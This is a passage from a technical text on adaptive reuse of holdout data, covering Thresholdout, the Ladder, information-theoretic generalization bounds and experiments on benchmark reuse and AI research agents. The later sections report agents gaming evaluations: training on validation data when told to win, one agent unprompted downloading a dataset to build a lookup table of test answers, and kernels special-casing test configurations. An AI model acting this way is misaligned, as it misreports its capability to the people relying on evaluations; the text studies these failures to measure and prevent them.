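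Huh's mechanism estimates each answer from the prior and a short list of corrections, without using differential privacy or adding noise. When an estimate differs too much from the sample average, the mechanism adds the query to the list. The list never has more than about $1/(\lambda\alpha^2)$ entries, so there are relatively few possible records of when and how the mechanism updated it. Once we fix the random choices of the analyst and the mechanism, each record determines the analyst's whole sequence of queries, so a union bound over the records covers every query the analyst could ask.

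The required sample size is of order

$$\frac{\log(k/\alpha)}{\lambda\alpha^4}+\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{\alpha^2}.$$

At a tolerance of 5 points, $1/\alpha^4$ is 160,000, so the logarithmic growth helps only when the number of queries is very large. The team would also need an accurate simulator, which is realistic for designed experiments and computer simulations but not for a river.

### What a team gives up

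A team that adopts one of these mechanisms gets less informative answers. With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout usually does not show whether a change to the classifier improved its holdout score by half a point. This protects the team from false gains like the one in the tuning example, where 100 worthless changes raised the score by 1.8 points, but it also hides real improvements of that size. On a mature benchmark, where competing models often differ by less than a point, the team would need a much smaller threshold and therefore a much larger holdout.

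Once Thresholdout has used up its budget, the team needs new holdout data. Teams that see each other's results must share a single budget, because each new query may depend on any of the earlier answers. A team can make the budget last longer with a one-sided test that reacts only when a model does better on the training set than on the holdout. Dwork and colleagues describe this option for cases where only overly optimistic training scores matter.

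The guarantees assume independent data from one fixed distribution, so they do not automatically extend to correlated data or to data that the team collects in response to earlier answers. They also require that the learner access the holdout only through the mechanism. A single exact score from outside the mechanism breaks the privacy guarantee, and a learner that can read the holdout file can memorize the labels. The team therefore has to keep the holdout, from the start, on a system that the learner cannot access, because noise added later does not remove the information that earlier exact scores revealed.

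## Limiting the information that selection takes from the data

Differential privacy limits what the answers reveal about any single holdout photo. Another approach limits how much they reveal about the holdout as a whole. If the team's choices depend on the holdout through only a few bits, the team can overfit the holdout only slightly, however it searches. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews several ways to measure this information, the simplest of which is to count the possible transcripts.

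### Counting transcripts

Suppose the team learns about the holdout only through a mechanism, and the transcript can take at most $M$ different forms. A union bound over $M$ models then covers the whole search:

1. Fix everything else that affects the search, such as the training data and the team's random choices. None of this depends on the holdout. The transcript alone now determines the final model.
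2. Imagine running the search once for every possible transcript, giving the team those answers whatever the holdout contains. This produces a list of at most $M$ models that does not depend on the holdout photos.
3. The real search follows one of these transcripts, so its final model is on the list. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the final model's error on the $n$ holdout photos is within
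$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$
of its true error.

Adaptive choices do not widen the margin, because the list already contains every branch the search could have taken. The table gives this margin for 10,000 holdout photos at 95% confidence.

| Feedback from the holdout | Possible transcripts | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 100 yes/no answers, at most 5 of them "yes" | about 79 million | 3.3 points |
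| 100 yes/no answers | about $10^{30}$ | 6.0 points |
| 100 scores rounded to whole percentages | about $10^{200}$ | 15.3 points |
| 100 exact scores | about $10^{400}$ | 21.5 points |

A "yes" might mean that a new model makes at least 50 fewer mistakes than the best one so far. If the mechanism stops after the fifth "yes", most of the transcript is a predictable series of "no" answers. The margin is then only 4.1 points, even with 1,000 questions.

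Dwork and colleagues base a mechanism called SparseValidate on this count. It answers any yes/no question about the holdout, not just questions about averages. For example, an analyst who has sorted the training photos into clusters can ask whether the same method finds similar clusters in the holdout. If a question chosen in advance would get a wrong "yes" with probability at most $p$, an adaptively chosen one gets it with probability at most $Mp$. The disadvantage is that, for a fixed tolerance, the number of "yes" answers can grow only in proportion to $n$, up to logarithmic factors, while Thresholdout's noise allows nearly $n^2$ overfitted queries.

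### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt apply the same idea to competition leaderboards in *The Ladder*. The organizer chooses a step $\eta$, and the mechanism treats each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's error on the holdout.
2. If this is more than $\eta$ below the error now on the leaderboard, replace the old figure with the new one, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, show the old figure again.

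Since errors lie between 0 and 1, the figure can change only about $1/\eta$ times. To write down the transcript of $k$ submissions, it is enough to list when the figure changed and what it changed to, which takes about $(1/\eta+2)\log_2(4k/\eta)$ bits. A larger step shortens the transcript but makes the leaderboard coarser. The best compromise is a step of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. If $h_i$ is the $i$-th submission and $R_t$ the figure shown after $t$ submissions, then with high probability

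$$\max_{t\le k}\Big|\min_{i\le t}L_D(h_i)-R_t\Big|\;\le\;O\!\left(\Big(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\Big)^{1/3}\right).$$

The Ladder's guarantee is weaker than the accuracy required in the game between analyst and mechanism. The leaderboard tracks the true error of the best model so far, but a team whose new model does not beat the previous best by the step size does not learn how good that model is. The Ladder can therefore handle far more than $n^2$ submissions without contradicting the limit for efficient mechanisms, which applies when every query needs an accurate answer.

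With 10,000 photos and the constants from the proof, the guaranteed error is about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 points for a million. The number of submissions has little effect on this guarantee, but both figures are too large to separate close competitors. Blum and Hardt also prove that every leaderboard has a worst-case error of at least order $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$, even for models fixed in advance.

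A practical version of the Ladder replaces the fixed step with a test of whether the new model beats the old one by more than one standard error of the difference. This version has no proof, but it held up well against an attack that used random classifiers on 4,000 labels. Record scores become rare as the search goes on. Among 1,000 random classifiers, only about seven on average beat all earlier ones, so the attacker has about seven useful votes to combine instead of 1,000. The organizer must stop teams from opening extra accounts because, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the sample size that the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

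Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the feedback to one bit, which tells the learner whether a model beats the best so far. They use this version in experiments with AI research agents. The first model always counts as an improvement, so there are $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possible transcripts in which the $j$-th improvement comes within $T$ submissions. With 5,000 holdout points, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. All seven margins hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so each successive best model gets an error certificate.

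### Mutual information

Counting gives a transcript that almost never occurs the same weight as a common one. *Mutual information* takes these probabilities into account. For a sample $S$ and an output $W$, such as a transcript or a trained model, it is

$$I(S;W)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(W\mid S)}{P(W)}\right],$$

where $P(W)$ is the probability of the output averaged over all samples the team might have drawn. It is zero if the output does not depend on the sample, and at most $\ln M$ if there are $M$ possible outputs. It also equals the average divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior is $P(W)$, the best prior on average, which the team cannot compute because the distribution is unknown.

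Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used mutual information to bound the bias from selecting one of finitely many estimates. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the bound to infinite hypothesis classes. For error rates it becomes

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L_D(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}}.$$

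One hundred yes/no answers contain at most 69.3 nats of information, so with 10,000 photos the average gap is at most 5.9 percentage points. If each answer has a 1% chance of being "yes", whatever the earlier answers were, the answers contain 5.6 nats in total and the bound falls to 1.7 percentage points.

Russo and Zou count only the information that the choice contains about the estimates, which can be much less than what it contains about the whole sample. Suppose a biologist measures many normally distributed biomarkers, picks the one with the highest sample variance and reports its average. The choice depends heavily on the data, but for normal data the sample variance is independent of the sample average, so the reported average has no selection bias. The choice also contains less information about the estimates when one candidate is clearly the best, which fits the finding that selection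 distorts confidence intervals less when effects are strong.

Their approach also explains why noise helps. If a normally distributed score has standard deviation $s$ and the mechanism adds normal noise with standard deviation $t$, the answer reveals at most $\frac12\ln(1+s^2/t^2)$ nats. In the majority-vote attack with 400 classifiers and 10,000 photos, $s$ is 0.5 points. Setting $t$ to 1 point limits the total information from the 400 answers to 45 nats and the average gap to 4.7 points, and the actual gain is 2.8 points. Setting $t$ to 5 points lowers these limits to 2 nats and 1.0 point, and the actual gain is 0.6 points.

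A learner can also limit the information by choosing its model at random. The *Gibbs algorithm* picks model $h$ with probability proportional to $Q(h)e^{-\lambda L_S(h)}$, where $Q$ is a prior and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the choice favours a good fit. Xu and Raginsky consider a list of models in which the $i$-th has prior weight $6/(\pi^2i^2)$. If the best model is $i$-th on the list and $\lambda=\sqrt n$, the learner's expected true error exceeds that model's by at most about $(2\ln i+1)/\sqrt n$. This bound resembles the oracle bound for structural risk minimization, but the learner uses randomness instead of an explicit penalty.

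### Rare failures and infinite values

Mutual information bounds the average gap, which can be small even when the gap is large in a few runs. Suppose the 10,000 holdout labels are coin flips, and a learner memorizes all of them in 1% of its runs and ignores them in the rest. Its output contains 100 bits of information about the labels on average. The average gap is only half a percentage point, but the gap is 50 points in the runs where the learner memorizes the labels.

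A high-probability guarantee based on mutual information alone is therefore expensive. Xu and Raginsky prove that the gap is at most $\alpha$, except with probability $\delta$, if

$$n\ge\frac{2}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac{I(S;W)}{\delta}+\ln\frac2\delta\right).$$

For a mutual information of 8 nats, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, this requires about 131,000 photos. If the team knows that only 3,000 transcripts are possible, which is also 8 nats, a counting argument requires only about 2,300 photos.

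Dwork and colleagues introduced *max-information* to get high-probability guarantees. It replaces the average with the largest value:

$$I_\infty(S;W)=\log_2\max_{s,w}\frac{P(S=s\mid W=w)}{P(S=s)}.$$

If the max-information between the sample and the learner's output is $k$ bits, then an event with probability at most $p$ for every fixed output has probability at most $2^kp$ when the output depends on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality therefore still holds, with its failure probability multiplied by $2^k$. An approximate version adds $\beta$ to the failure probability.

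Approximate max-information lets a team combine bounds from counting possible outputs with bounds from differential privacy. Suppose one stage of a search on 10,000 photos is differentially private with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\delta=0$, and another gives 20 yes/no answers. With $\beta=0.01$ for each stage, the first has approximate max-information of at most 7.6 bits and the second at most 26.6 bits. The sum, 34.2 bits, gives a margin of 3.7 points at 95% confidence.

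Max-information can also be misleading. Russo and Zou point out that as one candidate pulls ahead of the others, selection bias falls while max-information rises without limit, because choosing any other candidate becomes rarer and more informative. Approximate max-information reduces this problem but does not always remove it.

Both measures can also be infinite for simple deterministic learners. Suppose a learner labels a photo "seabass" if it is at least as bright as the dimmest seabass in the sample. The threshold is a real number copied from one photo, and if brightness varies continuously, its exact value contains infinitely many bits. Yet the class of such thresholds has VC dimension 1, so uniform convergence holds for it.

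Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, solve this problem with a construction from the proof of uniform convergence, where coin tosses decide which photo from each of $n$ pairs goes into the sample. *Conditional mutual information* (CMI) measures how much someone who can already see all $2n$ photos learns about the coin tosses from the trained model. Each toss carries one bit, or $\ln 2$ nats, so CMI is at most $n\ln 2$ nats.

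If a model depends on only $k$ of the sample photos, its CMI is at most $k\ln(2n)$. For the brightness threshold and 10,000 photos, this limit is 9.9 nats. The average gap is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$, or 4.5 points. A sharper bound limits the average true error to twice the average training error plus $3\,\mathrm{CMI}/n$. If the threshold always fits the sample perfectly, this bound is 0.3 points.

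These are again averages. The basic theory gives only a weak high-probability bound, which in this example allows a chance of up to 32% that the gap is 10 points or more.

### Composition and computation

A measure is useful for a long adaptive search only if it combines over many steps and can be calculated or at least bounded. The table compares the measures with differential privacy on both counts.

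| Measure | Total over many adaptive steps | How to bound it for a real learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of transcripts | Logarithms add up | Count the answers the mechanism allows |
| Mutual information | Adds up, with each step conditional on earlier outputs | Use counts or the amount of noise |
| Max-information | Adds up, as do the values of $\beta$ | Use counts or differential privacy with $\delta=0$ |
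| Conditional mutual information | Adds up for steps fixed in advance; adaptive steps need a stricter version | Use VC dimension, differential privacy or the number of photos the model depends on |
| Differential privacy | $\varepsilon$ grows like $\sqrt k$ for $k$ equally private steps, when $\varepsilon$ is small | Calculate it from the noise |

The growth rates for mutual information and privacy are consistent. If each step is $\varepsilon$-differentially private, it reveals at most $\varepsilon^2n/2$ nats. After $k$ steps, the bound on the average gap is $\varepsilon\sqrt k/2$, which also grows like $\sqrt k$. Through the transfer theorem, differential privacy also gives a high-probability guarantee for every distribution.

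Calculating mutual information exactly would require knowing how the output varies over all the samples the team could have drawn, and the team has only one. Russo and Zou estimate it in a simulation by rerunning a variable-selection program on resampled data, but a team cannot rerun months of human decisions. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) derives bounds for training algorithms that add noise at every step, which ordinary training does not do.

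Restricting the mechanism is easier than measuring the learner, because whoever holds the data can limit the number of "yes" answers or add noise without knowing how the learner works.

### What the learner already knows

Like the privacy guarantees, all these bounds assume that the learner gets information about the holdout only through the mechanism. The counting proof uses this assumption to make the list of $M$ models independent of the holdout photos. A language model may break the assumption if its pretraining data included the holdout. It could then write the holdout labels into its first classifier without querying the mechanism. Counting would give $M=1$ and a margin of 1.4 points, but if the labels were coin flips, the gap between the classifier's holdout accuracy and its true accuracy would be 50 points.

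A short description doesn't prevent overfitting to the holdout if the model reading it has memorized the holdout. Bertran and colleagues also consider a search that passes its result to a second model only as a short text message, from which that model trains a classifier. For messages of at most 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the margin with 10,000 holdout examples is 13.4 percentage points. Their theorem requires the rule that turns messages into classifiers to be independent of the holdout. A second model that has memorized the holdout violates this requirement, and a message telling it to use the answers it remembers fits easily into 32 tokens and produces a perfect holdout score.

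Pretraining on papers that report which methods did best on a benchmark partially leaks the benchmark's test set, and counting the learner's later queries does not account for this information. A team can avoid both full and partial leaks by collecting the holdout after pretraining ends and keeping it private.

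## Experiments on reused benchmarks, automated tuning and AI research agents

An analyst who deliberately exploits exact holdout scores can inflate them by several points with a few hundred submissions. Most people who reuse a test set don't intend to inflate their scores, and only experiments can show how often they do so by accident. Early studies examined benchmarks that researchers had already used for years. Later studies follow tuning programs and AI agents, which can try far more candidates than a person would and leave a complete record.

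### New test sets for old benchmarks

One way to find out whether models have overfitted a test set is to build a second test set by the same procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for the CIFAR-10 photos in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). A broad range of neural networks lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy on the new photos. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they and their colleagues added ImageNet and tested more models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

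Recht and colleagues conclude that these drops occurred because the models do poorly on photos slightly harder than the original ones, and not because years of reuse had adapted the models to the old test sets. If researchers had gradually adapted their models to chance features of the old test photos, more of the later models' scores would come from those features, and a one-point gain on the old test set would bring less than one point on the new one. Instead, gains on the old sets went with larger gains on the new ones.

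This evidence is good but indirect. Nobody can repeat the original data collection exactly, so every comparison mixes the effects of reuse and a changed distribution. If all models overfit equally by a point or two, it would be impossible to detect within an 11-point drop.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) mostly avoids this problem by studying machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants receive the whole test set without labels and submit predictions for all of it. The server scores the predictions separately on a public and a private part of the test set, and participants don't know which examples are in which. They see only their public score during the competition, but the private score decides who wins. When the split is random, both parts come from the same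 distribution, so the difference between a model's two scores estimates how far the model has overfitted the public part.

Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. For those scored by accuracy, they compared public and private scores for all submissions, then for the top 10%, where they expected the most overfitting. They also calculated how likely the observed differences would be if nobody had overfitted. The two scores agreed closely in most competitions. The evidence was less clear for the best submissions, but any overfitting typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

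Most of the exceptions had other explanations. One competition used brain recordings from seven people and divided the test set by person, so the public and private parts had different distributions. Another ranked 3,528 submissions on 400 public and 100 private examples. With 100 examples, even the score of a single model fixed in advance has a margin of error of 13.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

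These results are far from the worst case. The competition to tell dogs from cats, which is not among the exceptions, received 1,225 submissions and had 3,750 public photos. A single attacker making that many submissions with the majority-vote attack would have gained about 18 points on the public photos without learning anything about dogs or cats.

Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable. Their data do not fully support this doubt. Kaggle participants know that a hidden score will decide the result, so they have nothing to gain from overfitting the public part of the test set and some reason to avoid it. Researchers who publish their scores on a fully public benchmark don't have that reason. The study also leaves out regression competitions, where participants predict a number instead of a category.

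### Why ordinary reuse may do little harm

Bertran and colleagues review several explanations for these results. One, from Horia Mania and colleagues, is that the models people submit are very similar. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90% of 10,000 photos. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 18% of the photos, and chance alone would move the difference between their scores by about 0.42 points. If exactly one is right on only 4% of the photos, that figure is at most 0.20 points. Chance therefore produces much smaller score differences among a thousand near-copies of one model than among a thousand unrelated models.

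A second, partial explanation is Feldman and colleagues' result that attacks gain less when there are many possible labels. It does not explain why several Kaggle competitions with only two labels also had little overfitting.

Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt instead modeled the analyst's behavior. Their "natural analysts" give more weight to recent results or stay close to where they started, so they would be unlikely to combine 400 old scores into one vote. The model may describe people fairly well, but it is less reassuring about a program that logs every score and can reread the log before each step.

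None of these explanations is a guarantee for a particular search, because a team would have to verify that its models are similar enough or its analyst is restrained enough.

### Overtuning in automated search

Automated tuning does not involve human habits. A *hyperparameter* is a setting fixed before training, such as the size of a network or the strength of a penalty. Tuning programs try many configurations and keep the one with the lowest validation error. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this procedure gives a poor result.

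They define *overtuning* by looking at the configurations that were in the lead at some point in the search. If $\lambda^*_t$ is the leader after $t$ trials, the overtuning at that point is

$$L_D(\lambda^*_t)-\min_{s\le t}L_D(\lambda^*_s),$$

where $L_D(\lambda)$ is the true error of the model trained with configuration $\lambda$. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement over the first configuration that any leader achieved. Suppose the seabass team's first configuration has a true error of 15%, a later leader has 11%, and the final one has 12%. The overtuning is 1 point and the relative overtuning is 0.25, because the team lost a quarter of what it had gained. If the final error were 16%, the relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the team would have done better not to tune. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

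Error certificates bound the gap between validation error and true error, which is different from overtuning. If validation error is 3 points below true error for every configuration, the team still picks the best one.

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed seven published collections of tuning runs. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10% had severe overtuning. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some overtuning and over 15% had severe overtuning.

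These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the first configuration by more than 0.001 on the test set, because the ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. The omitted runs include any in which the first configuration was the best leader and tuning could only do harm, so 10% may understate how often tuning does harm. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the true errors are estimated from a finite test set. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, which makes the final configuration look worse by comparison.

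Schneider and colleagues analyzed 14,400 random-search runs from one collection to find out what drives overtuning. Each run tried 500 configurations on a two-class problem. Using 5,000 rows of data instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of any overtuning. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the error over 25 splits of the data, cut the odds by about 38% compared with a single holdout. The odds were about five times higher for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, than for a simple linear model. Longer searches also raised the odds, but the effect levelled off before the end of the 500 trials.

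Random search draws its configurations without looking at any scores, so the only adaptive choice in these runs is the final selection, and the ordinary union bound covers them. With a fifth of the rows held out, the margin for 500 models is about 22 percentage points on a dataset of 500 rows and about 7 on one of 5,000. The theory for a fixed list of models therefore leads us to expect overtuning on small datasets.

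Adaptive tuning programs did not do clearly worse than random search. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to earlier scores and uses it to choose the next configuration. The two versions in the study overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the fitted model may smooth out some of the noise in individual scores.

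### Research agents with a narrow channel

AI research agents have much more freedom than tuning programs because they write the training code. They also allow an experiment that is impossible with people, since a researcher can start a fresh copy that remembers nothing of the earlier search. Bertran and colleagues use this to test another explanation for why reusing benchmarks does little harm, which is that successful strategies have short descriptions. The idea builds on a 2021 proposal by Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang, who asked how much information an expert who knows the field but has not seen the benchmark results would need to rebuild the model.

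The experiment covered eight datasets. Five were classification tasks: census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other three involved language modelling, image generation and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus played three roles:

1. The *explorer* edited a training program, trained a model, received its exact validation score, and repeated this for up to several hundred rounds. It could not see the validation examples. Its instructions were neutral, telling it to try a range of approaches and let the metric decide.
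2. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, a *compressor* read the record of the search and described the strategy in at most 64 or at most 32 tokens. Other agents checked the description for gaps before it became final.
3. A fresh *reproducer* received only the description, the training data and some starter code. It wrote its own program, without any tuning, and the experimenters then scored the resulting model.

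The descriptions included the network type, the optimizer and the learning rate. With 32-token descriptions, the reproducer matched the explorer's validation score at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With 64 tokens, the total was the same. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10.

The descriptions did carry information. When Bertran and colleagues left the description blank on six datasets, reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt and never approached its later ones. In a separate language-modelling test, where the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices, performance held up with a 16-token description but collapsed with an 8-token one, which omitted details such as the batch size.

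A "match" here means that the explorer's relative advantage was at most 5%. A reproducer with 89.5% accuracy therefore matches an explorer with 94%, so the test could miss several points of overfitting. The formal bound for 32-token messages is also loose, with a margin of about 19 points for CIFAR-10's 5,000 validation images, and it applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues got more direct evidence from a further holdout that no agent ever queried. The explorer's scores on it closely followed its validation scores on all eight datasets, even though the explorer had received exact scores throughout.

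In a second set of runs, the explorer received only one bit per submission, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, these explorers did as well on the untouched holdout as those with exact scores, or slightly better. Apparently the strategies the explorers were choosing between differed enough that a yes or no was sufficient.

One-bit feedback also gives the explorer's own models a certificate. For 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the margins are the 2.4 to 4.7 points given earlier. Those margins use Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for scores that vary as much as possible, as they do when a model is right half the time. The scores of a model that is right 94% of the time vary less, and a sharper inequality that accounts for this can give smaller margins. The table gives the results for the last model in each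 classification run.

| Dataset | Validation examples | Accuracy | Hoeffding margin | Sharper margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Census records | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 4.7 points | 2.5 points |

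Validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0 to 1.9 points, always within the margins. In some runs the intervals for early and late models did not overlap, which certifies that the agent made real progress.

The certificate depends on limits that the experimenters set before the search. With 5,000 examples and 1,000 submissions instead of 50, the Hoeffding margin for the last model would be about 6.4 points if the search still had to stop after seven improvements. It would be about 14 points if the search allowed up to 50 improvements, and about 26 with no limit on improvements. The small gaps in these experiments suggest that agents searching this way extract little information from the validation data, but they do not bound how much a longer search or a more capable agent would extract.

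Another complication is that Claude's training data probably included a great deal about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained networks on ImageNet but acknowledge that they cannot fully exclude contamination. The gene data are the best check because the experimenters generated them artificially. On these data, the reproducers matched the explorer at all four checkpoints.

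### Agents told to win at all costs

If short descriptions work because the strategies are sound, the descriptions should fail when a high score comes from exploiting the validation data. To test this, Bertran and colleagues made cheating easy by giving explorers the labeled validation examples and telling them that their sole objective was to maximize the validation score. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set, to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that a model could predict well only by memorizing them.

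The agents soon began to train on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result in relative terms. New reproducers then received descriptions of up to 128 tokens. Bertran and colleagues raised an alarm whenever a reproducer did more than 5% worse than the explorer.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitted by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
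| Overfitted by less, or not at all | 6 | 58 |

The test caught every serious case, with six false alarms. The serious cases were easy to catch because the explorers' advantage came from training on data that the reproducers did not have, and the reproducers were told to ignore any advice to use such data. Bertran and colleagues say they did not try to model every subtle form of overuse. An agent that gained two points by exploiting exact scores, as in the majority-vote attack, would stay below both thresholds.

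### Missed medals on MLE-bench

Results from another benchmark, MLE-bench, seem to suggest the opposite. It consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions, and agents are scored by how often they would have won a medal. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran several agents on 22 of these competitions for 24 hours each. The agents built up a collection of candidate programs, used validation scores to choose which to develop further, and submitted the one with the best score.

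The validation scores of one widely used agent kept rising over the hours of its run, while its test scores levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues calculated that if the agents had chosen their final submissions by test score, their medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher than the actual rates of roughly 40% to 47%. If test scores had also guided the search, the rates would have been 9.4 to 16.6 points higher than the actual ones, depending on the agent. For the two agents with the more elaborate search methods, choosing the final submission by test score accounted for the whole gain. Toledo and colleagues call this "systematic overfitting".

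The loss of 9 to 13 points in medals measures how often an agent had a medal-winning program but submitted something else, not the error in its validation scores. A small difference in accuracy can decide a medal, so scores that are accurate to within a point may still lead to many wrong choices. The small gaps that Bertran and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the missed medals that Toledo and colleagues reported.

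The comparison also exaggerates the loss, because the imaginary chooser benefits from luck on the test set. Suppose an agent has ten equally good programs, and each has an independent 10% chance of a medal, depending on which examples are in the test set. Any method of choosing that doesn't use the test scores wins a medal 10% of the time, but choosing by test score wins one 65% of the time. Real programs resemble each other, so the effect is smaller in practice. Still, Toledo and colleagues found that submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best result added about 10 points, and some of that gain must come from having three tries.

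### Noise or overfitting?

In March 2026, several of the same researchers returned to the question in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that the agents' scores had been unreliable from the start. In the earlier setup, each agent wrote its own evaluation code and reported its own score, and the split between training and validation data could change from one program to the next. A program could rank first because of a lucky split or a bug. In one case, faulty code gave perfect validation scores whatever the data, which ruined the rest of the search.

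Before the search begins, AIRA2 splits the labelled data once into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search, and 10% for choosing the final submission. Agents never see the labels in the last two parts. A process separate from the agents scores every program on the same examples and returns only the score.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 MLE-bench competitions, using the percentage of human competitors it would have beaten.

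| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents evaluate themselves | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8% | 76.0% |

With the fixed evaluation, results kept improving over three days. To check for overfitting, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also chose the final program by the scores that had guided the search, instead of by the untouched 10%. If the search had adapted to those examples, the programs chosen this way should have been clearly worse, but it made almost no difference. They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorization of the validation data, had caused the earlier decline.

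A fixed division of the data helps partly because every program is scored on the same examples, which makes comparisons less noisy. Suppose two programs are each right 90% of the time. If each is scored on its own random sample of 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If both are scored on the same 1,000 examples and exactly one of them is right on 4% of these, the standard error is at most 0.6 points. The new system also hid the labels and stopped agents from reporting their own scores, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

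The conclusion is convincing for searches of this length, but it concerns only which program the agent picks. The scores that guided the search could all be somewhat too high without changing that choice, so the result does not guarantee that the winning program's score is accurate. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

A hidden validation set also doesn't help if the answers are available elsewhere. The same system attempted 20 research tasks from another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, and beat the best published result on 11 of them. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code, they found that only six of the 11 were clean. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the answers to the test questions and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score,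 though nobody had told it to cheat. None of the bounds on adaptive reuse applies in this case, as with a memorized holdout.

### Programs that recognize the test

In a later study, agents overfitted without access to any hidden answers. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. In each round, the model proposed a new version, and a test system measured its speed and correctness on a few configurations, such as particular input sizes. The new version replaced the old one if it scored higher. At the end, Gallego tested the winner once on a configuration not used in the search.

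The search produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. On the new configuration, 16 of them (30%) failed to show a similar gain. Gallego examined the code of all 16:

- Nine had tuned the code for the measured configurations and neglected the rest. One was 8.1 times as fast as the original when a certain parameter was 2, as it was in every measured configuration, but 10% slower when it was 3.
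- Two gave wrong results on the new configuration.
- Three relied on statistical features of the measured data, such as evenly spread values.
- Two were real improvements that had no room to show, because the hardware was already at its limit.

The instructions asked for code that worked for general parameters, and nobody prompted the models to exploit the test. In three tasks the instructions also revealed the final configuration by mistake, and some models wrote special code for it and passed. When Gallego removed the configuration from the instructions and reran the searches, the models no longer wrote special code for it.

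These failures are consistent with the results on CIFAR-10 and Kaggle, because the final configuration was deliberately different rather than a fresh draw from the same distribution. They do show that a search can overfit even when its result has a short description. "Optimize for the case where the parameter is 2" fits easily into 32 tokens. A short description limits overfitting only if there are many independent test examples. With three, even a program fixed in advance has a margin of 78 points.

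Gallego also proves that one-bit feedback can be exploited. After $k$ yes/no comparisons on $N$ test instances, a score can be too high by order $\sqrt{k/N}$, which matches the upper bound from counting transcripts. The attack requires programs that recognize which test instance they are running on and behave differently on each. The kernels in the experiment similarly checked the input size and switched to code written for the benchmark.

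## When the learner chooses its own data

The error bounds for fixed classes and fresh holdouts assume that each labelled photo is an independent draw from the distribution $D$ of future photos. This assumption fails when the learner controls its own data. If the learner chooses which photos people label, the labelled photos no longer follow $D$. If it decides when to stop, the sample size depends on the results so far. If it generates its own examples, the labels come from an earlier model instead of the river. A small hypothesis class does not prevent these failures, and the first one below occurs in a class of VC dimension 1.

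### Asking only about doubtful photos

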